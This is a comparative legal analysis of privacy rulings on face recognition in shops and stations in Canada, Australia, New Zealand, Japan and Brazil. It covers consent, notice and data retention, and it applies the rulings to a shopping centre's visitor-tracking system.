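In July 2018 a Reddit user posted a photograph of a directory screen at Chinook Centre, a mall in Calgary, showing program code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, had placed small cameras behind the glass of its touchscreen directories. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners investigated together and published their findings in *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020).

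Cadillac Fairview called its software Anonymous Video Analytics. From 31 May to 31 July 2018 it ran in directories at 12 malls and estimated the age and gender of the people in front of the screen. The company told the investigators that the software only detected faces, that each image existed for milliseconds, and that only anonymous estimates remained. It also submitted a report by an engineering professor in Israel, who concluded that nobody could trace the estimates back to a customer. The professor had examined parts of the program code and some correspondence, but not the vendor's database.

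The investigators copied records from a directory at the company's headquarters and found that the software included FaceNet, a face recognition network. For every face, the directory had sent the vendor, Mappedin, a list of numbers representing it (a face vector), along with age and gender estimates, a tracking number, the camera, the mall and the time. The investigators then obtained Mappedin's database, which was on a decommissioned server and held 5,061,324 face vectors. Mappedin couldn't explain why it had collected them, because the programmer responsible had left.

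Cadillac Fairview was right that the software overwrote the images within milliseconds, but wrong about the vectors the software made from them. A vendor can truthfully tell an operator that it doesn't store pictures while five million vectors remain on a server. At the size of the shopping centre's vectors, these would take up only about 10 GB, which could easily go unnoticed. Inspecting the records that leave the camera, as the investigators did, is safer than relying on the vendor's answer.

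The commissioners decided that the images, the vectors and the age and gender estimates were all personal information. The estimates would not have been personal information on their own, but they were stored with a face vector, a place and a time. This combination created more than a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person, which is the threshold in Canadian law. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had tried to identify people, but this didn't change their decision.

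Stickers on the mall doors carried a notice that cameras recorded visitors for "safety and security" and referred them to a privacy policy. The 5,000-word policy mentioned, about 2,300 words in, cameras that might help predict demographic information. An employee at a guest services desk seemed confused when the investigators asked for the policy. The commissioners wanted express opt-in consent at the directory, for example through a message on the screen, and said that people who refused should still be able to use the map.

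They also found that the company had kept the data too long, since Canadian law requires organisations to destroy or depersonalise information they no longer need. Taking the server out of service didn't count as destruction, because someone could easily restart it with all the data intact.

Cadillac Fairview disputed the findings, but it had already switched the software off. It deleted the vectors and the test videos except for material it needed for legal purposes. It refused to promise that it would get opt-in consent if it resumed the analysis. The commissioners closed the case as "well-founded and resolved", without a fine.

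In the same investigation, the commissioners cleared the company's phone tracking. Its Wi-Fi vendor hashed and randomised each phone's MAC address and recorded only the zone of the mall where the phone was. The commissioners saw no serious possibility of linking these records to a phone's owner. They had initially seen such a possibility for visitors who logged in to the Wi-Fi with a name and e-mail address, but accepted later evidence that the zone data could not in practice be linked to those accounts.

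The Canadian result was more lenient than the one JCDecaux got in France for hashed phone addresses. The French judges asked whether the company could follow the same phone around, while the Canadian commissioners asked whether anyone could identify the person carrying it. A camera operator that kept its video would have difficulty passing even the Canadian test.

### Australia: data held for milliseconds

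Australia's Privacy Act applies stricter rules to sensitive information, which includes biometric templates and biometric information that a system will use for automated identification. A company may collect sensitive information only with consent, unless an exception applies.

The hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. According to *Bunnings determination*, a factsheet from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the system captured the face of every person who came in, probably hundreds of thousands of people, and compared them with a list of people Bunnings considered a risk, for example because of past violence. In October 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the law by collecting these faces without consent and not properly informing customers.

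Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to overturn the decision, arguing that it hadn't collected anything from customers who weren't on the list. The system made the comparison in a server's working memory and deleted non-matching customers' data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to the law firm KWM's analysis, *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*.

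On 4 February 2026 the tribunal rejected this argument. Under the Act, a company collects information if it gathers it for inclusion in a record. The tribunal held that working memory counts as a record and that the law sets no minimum time for which the information must be held. It focused on why the system held the faces, which was to compare them. It also rejected the argument that the pictures were only biometric "samples" and not yet biometric information.

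An Australian vendor therefore can't avoid the Privacy Act by deleting vectors immediately. The shopping centre keeps its vectors for four hours, more than three million times as long as Bunnings kept its non-matches.

### The Australian exceptions to consent

Bunnings still won on the main point, because the tribunal accepted that it didn't need consent. Two exceptions matter most to shops:

- **Serious threat.** It must be unreasonable or impracticable to obtain consent, and the company must reasonably believe that it needs the information to prevent or lessen a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety.
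- **Unlawful activity.** The company must have reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and reasonably believe that it needs the information to take appropriate action.

Law firms describe the Bunnings ruling differently. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) presents it as a decision about serious threats, while KWM emphasises unlawful activity. The regulator's guidance treats the problem at Bunnings as both a serious threat and unlawful activity.

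Under either exception, the company has to show reasonable grounds for believing that face recognition was necessary, but doesn't have to prove that it was. "Necessary" means more than helpful but less than essential. The tribunal judged the grounds by how well the system worked, whether less intrusive methods were available, and whether the benefit was proportionate to the intrusion.

The tribunal's decision depended heavily on how it defined the problem. The Commissioner argued that the problem was retail crime in general, including crime by first-time offenders, whom a list of known faces can't catch. By that measure, the system would look only partly effective. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower definition, repeat offending by known people. A system that recognises known people suits that problem well, and the tribunal found that no other security measure could identify repeat offenders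 in the same way.

The facts were also unusual. Staff in a Bunnings store faced threatening or abusive behaviour at least every two to three days. The stores are large, have several entrances, let customers drive vehicles inside, and sell axes and screwdrivers that an offender could use as weapons. Rapid deletion had not kept Bunnings outside the law, but it helped its case here because it limited the intrusion.

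The tribunal upheld the findings about notice. Bunnings had used two signs at its entrances, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Facial recognition and privacy*. One mentioned only video surveillance, and the other read "Video surveillance, which may include facial recognition, is utilised". Neither sign explained the system's purpose. Bunnings argued that revealing the system in its privacy policy would help offenders, but the tribunal replied that advance notice can deter them. It also found that Bunnings should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment before starting. Klimt and colleagues report that the tribunal described the steps the company took as "random enquiries and actions".

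The Commissioner did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she called the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

### Kmart and the returns counter

Kmart's Australian stores used face recognition to combat refund fraud, in which someone takes an item from the shelf and asks for a refund as if they had bought it. Kind (2025) found in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* that the system ran in one store from June 2020 and in 28 by the end of 2021, and that Kmart stopped using it in July 2022.

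Kmart's system took five or six pictures of every person at the entrance and computed a vector from the best one. It did the same for anyone who went to the returns counter and compared the new vector with those of everyone who had entered that store. If a refund request looked suspicious, staff could open the video of the customer's arrival. A second database, shared between stores, held the faces of people Kmart suspected of fraud.

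Kmart's system re-identified people by face, which required it to store the face vectors of all its customers. The storage periods are blacked out in the published decision. Kmart argued that a shorter period would not have given it enough time to detect fraud, and that nobody could see the data of people who produced no match. Its supplier added that the vectors alone couldn't be used to reconstruct a face. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, considered none of this relevant to whether Kmart had collected sensitive information.

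Kind accepted that Kmart had reason to suspect fraud and that a senior manager genuinely believed in the system, but she found that belief unreasonable. The system was suited to only some of the five fraud techniques Kmart had described, and Kmart had less intrusive options. It could have attached electronic tags to its goods, demanded a receipt and photo identification, or moved the returns counter to the entrance so that customers didn't pass the shelves before asking for a refund. Kmart objected that an alternative should count only if it was equally effective, but Kind rejected that test.

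The OAIC also compared the value of the fraud with Kmart's total operations and profits, according to *Kmart's use of facial recognition to tackle refund fraud unlawful*. Kind ordered Kmart to apologise and to publish a description of the system. Kmart must keep the remaining data for 12 months after publishing the description and then destroy them. The delay probably gives customers time to complain while the evidence still exists.

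Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the decision, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. The tribunal designated its Bunnings ruling a guidance decision, so most tribunal members must take it into account in similar cases. Kmart can use the ruling's looser standard of reasonable belief. But Kmart faced refund fraud more than violence, and it stored every customer's face, whereas Bunnings deleted non-matches almost at once.

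### The updated Australian guidance

The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* guide, dated 29 July 2026, applies the Bunnings ruling to shops. A company should assess each store separately unless its stores are substantially similar. Scanning everyone would not be a proportionate response to less serious conduct that involves no violence or repeat offending. The shopping centre's 156 thefts a year are about as frequent as the incidents in a Bunnings store, but the centre couldn't rely on that comparison unless the thefts involved violence or repeat offenders.

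Visitor counting fits neither exception because it does not address a threat or a crime. A face-based counter would therefore need every visitor's consent. The guide says consent is likely to work mainly where customers book or become members before they arrive, and that a sign alone is generally not enough.

Some venues can instead rely on a law that requires face recognition. South Australia, for example, requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use it to keep out barred gamblers. A law that only required venues to exclude these gamblers would not be enough.

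The guide advises companies to delete non-matches immediately and to set an automatic expiry time for each kind of data. After a match, a company should consider keeping only the video of the incident and a note that the system found a match, without the template. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also cover automated decisions that could significantly affect people, which could include refusing someone entry because of a match.

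### New Zealand: a measured trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, tested face recognition in 25 stores for about six months in 2024. The system compared each customer's face with a store's list of people who had behaved violently or otherwise caused serious harm there. The privacy commissioner monitored the trial and found in *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* that it complied with the Privacy Act.

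The safeguards were a major reason for that finding. The system deleted nearly all faces within a minute. The stores didn't share their lists with one another, and staff weren't allowed to add children to them. Two trained employees had to check each alert, and Foodstuffs could not use the images as training data, RNZ (2025) reported.

Unlike the Canadian and Australian cases, the trial also produced an estimate of the system's effect. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT* describes the trial as effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents. An evaluation that also looked at stores without the system estimated an average 16% reduction in serious harmful behaviour. This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Employees recorded the incidents, so the figure also depends on how consistently they did so.

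The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand scanned more than 225.9 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. That is about 50,000 per store per day, far more than a supermarket's daily customers, so the system must have scanned the same people many times. It raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them. Nearly a third were not confirmed, which supports Sagen's criticism in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. There was only about one unconfirmed alert per 420,000 scans, but both rates matter because the low rate per scan doesn't help a customer whom a guard stops by mistake. The commissioner was also concerned about bias and the effects on Māori and Pacific people.

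New Zealand later adopted the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which has applied to new systems since November 2025 and to existing ones since August 2026. Operators must give clear notice and show that their processing is effective, that no less intrusive method would do, and that the benefits are in proportion to the risks, including cultural effects on Māori. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* notes that the code allows a limited trial before an operator must show necessity, so a shop can gather evidence of the kind Foodstuffs produced.

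The code covers behaviour such as gait as well as physical features. It probably applies to a tracking system that recognises visitors by their build, but not to one that uses only their clothes.

### Japan: the Osaka Station plan

In November 2013 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) announced an experiment in the Osaka Station building. From April 2014, about 90 cameras were to track people through the building by their facial features, to study whether such data would help in an evacuation. NICT planned to discard the pictures after extracting the features. Passengers would have had little choice about taking part, since many have to pass through the station every day. After public criticism, NICT postponed the experiment in March 2014.

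An independent committee reported in October 2014. It didn't conclude that the plan was unlawful, but it wanted NICT to explain the risk of identification beforehand, offer a way to avoid the cameras, and make it obvious at a glance whether each camera was running. It also wanted the institute to check the experiment regularly and publish the results, and to sign a contract with anyone who received the flow statistics.

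These conditions would also suit the shopping centre. Visitors learn more from a camera that shows whether it is on than from a sign at the door.

Japanese ministries and an industry consortium later published a guidebook on the commercial use of camera images, which they have revised several times. It covers typical uses, such as estimating customers' age, following their paths through a shop and recognising repeat visitors. The non-binding guidebook recommends telling people both before a project starts and while the cameras are running.

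Since 2017 Japan's privacy law has treated facial features as personal information if a computer can use them to recognise someone. The same rule covers the way a person walks, but not clothing. Collecting facial features generally doesn't require consent, because Japan doesn't classify them as sensitive information.

In January 2026 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission set out plans to tighten these rules. Companies using facial feature data would have to publish certain information about it, and people could demand that a company stop using their data without first showing a violation. Companies could no longer rely on the rule that lets them share data unless the person objects. An operator in Japan should check how much of the plan is in force before choosing a design.

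### Brazil: advertising screens on the metro

In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras on platform doors at several stations. The software detected faces and estimated passengers' age, gender and emotional reaction to the adverts. ViaQuatro said the system did not identify passengers or store their images.

Idec, a consumer organisation, sued ViaQuatro, and in September 2018 a court ordered the company to switch the cameras off. In May 2021 a São Paulo court ordered ViaQuatro to pay R$100,000 in collective damages and prohibited it from capturing passengers' images and other data this way without first giving them clear information and getting their consent. An appeal court increased the damages to R$500,000 in May 2023.

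The EDPB gives the example of a shop owner whose similar screen can fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR. The Brazilian courts still required consent, partly because passengers can't easily avoid a metro platform and had received no clear explanation.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Storage time | Notice | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Fairview | Images: milliseconds. Vectors: until investigators found them | Door stickers about security, long privacy policy | None; regulators required opt-in |
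| Bunnings | Non-matches: 4.17 milliseconds on average | Signs too vague | None; tribunal accepted an exception |
| Kmart | All entrants' faces and vectors; periods not public | Inadequate | None; regulator found no exception, review pending |
| Foodstuffs | Nearly all faces: under a minute | Signs in trial stores | None; not required |
| Osaka Station | Pictures: until feature extraction, as planned | Committee wanted much more | None planned; committee wanted a way to avoid the cameras |
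| ViaQuatro | None, according to the company | No clear explanation | None; court required it |

All six systems analysed faces. The Australian exceptions to consent matter mainly for faces and other biometric traits, because an operator doesn't need an exception for information that isn't sensitive. In her decision, Kind described biometric characteristics as unique and hard to change, and gave gait as an example. A coat doesn't fit that description, and it is unclear whether the centre's mixed vectors do. The Foodstuffs finding is also of little help in assessing body-based tracking, because a list of violent offenders that relied on clothing would be almost useless once they changed their clothes.

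Other parts of these decisions apply whichever feature the software uses to track people. The Australian ruling on working memory interprets "collection" for all personal information, so it covers a body vector held for a few seconds if the operator can reasonably identify the person. The Brazilian order covered images and other data as well as face templates. Canada's duty to destroy data covers any personal information on a vendor's old server.

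Canada's consent rule may affect the shopping centre most. The commissioners' guidelines generally require express consent for sensitive information and for any use that people wouldn't reasonably expect. Even if a Canadian mall persuaded a regulator that its 512 numbers are less sensitive than a face template, it could still need express consent, because few visitors expect software to follow them from shop to shop.
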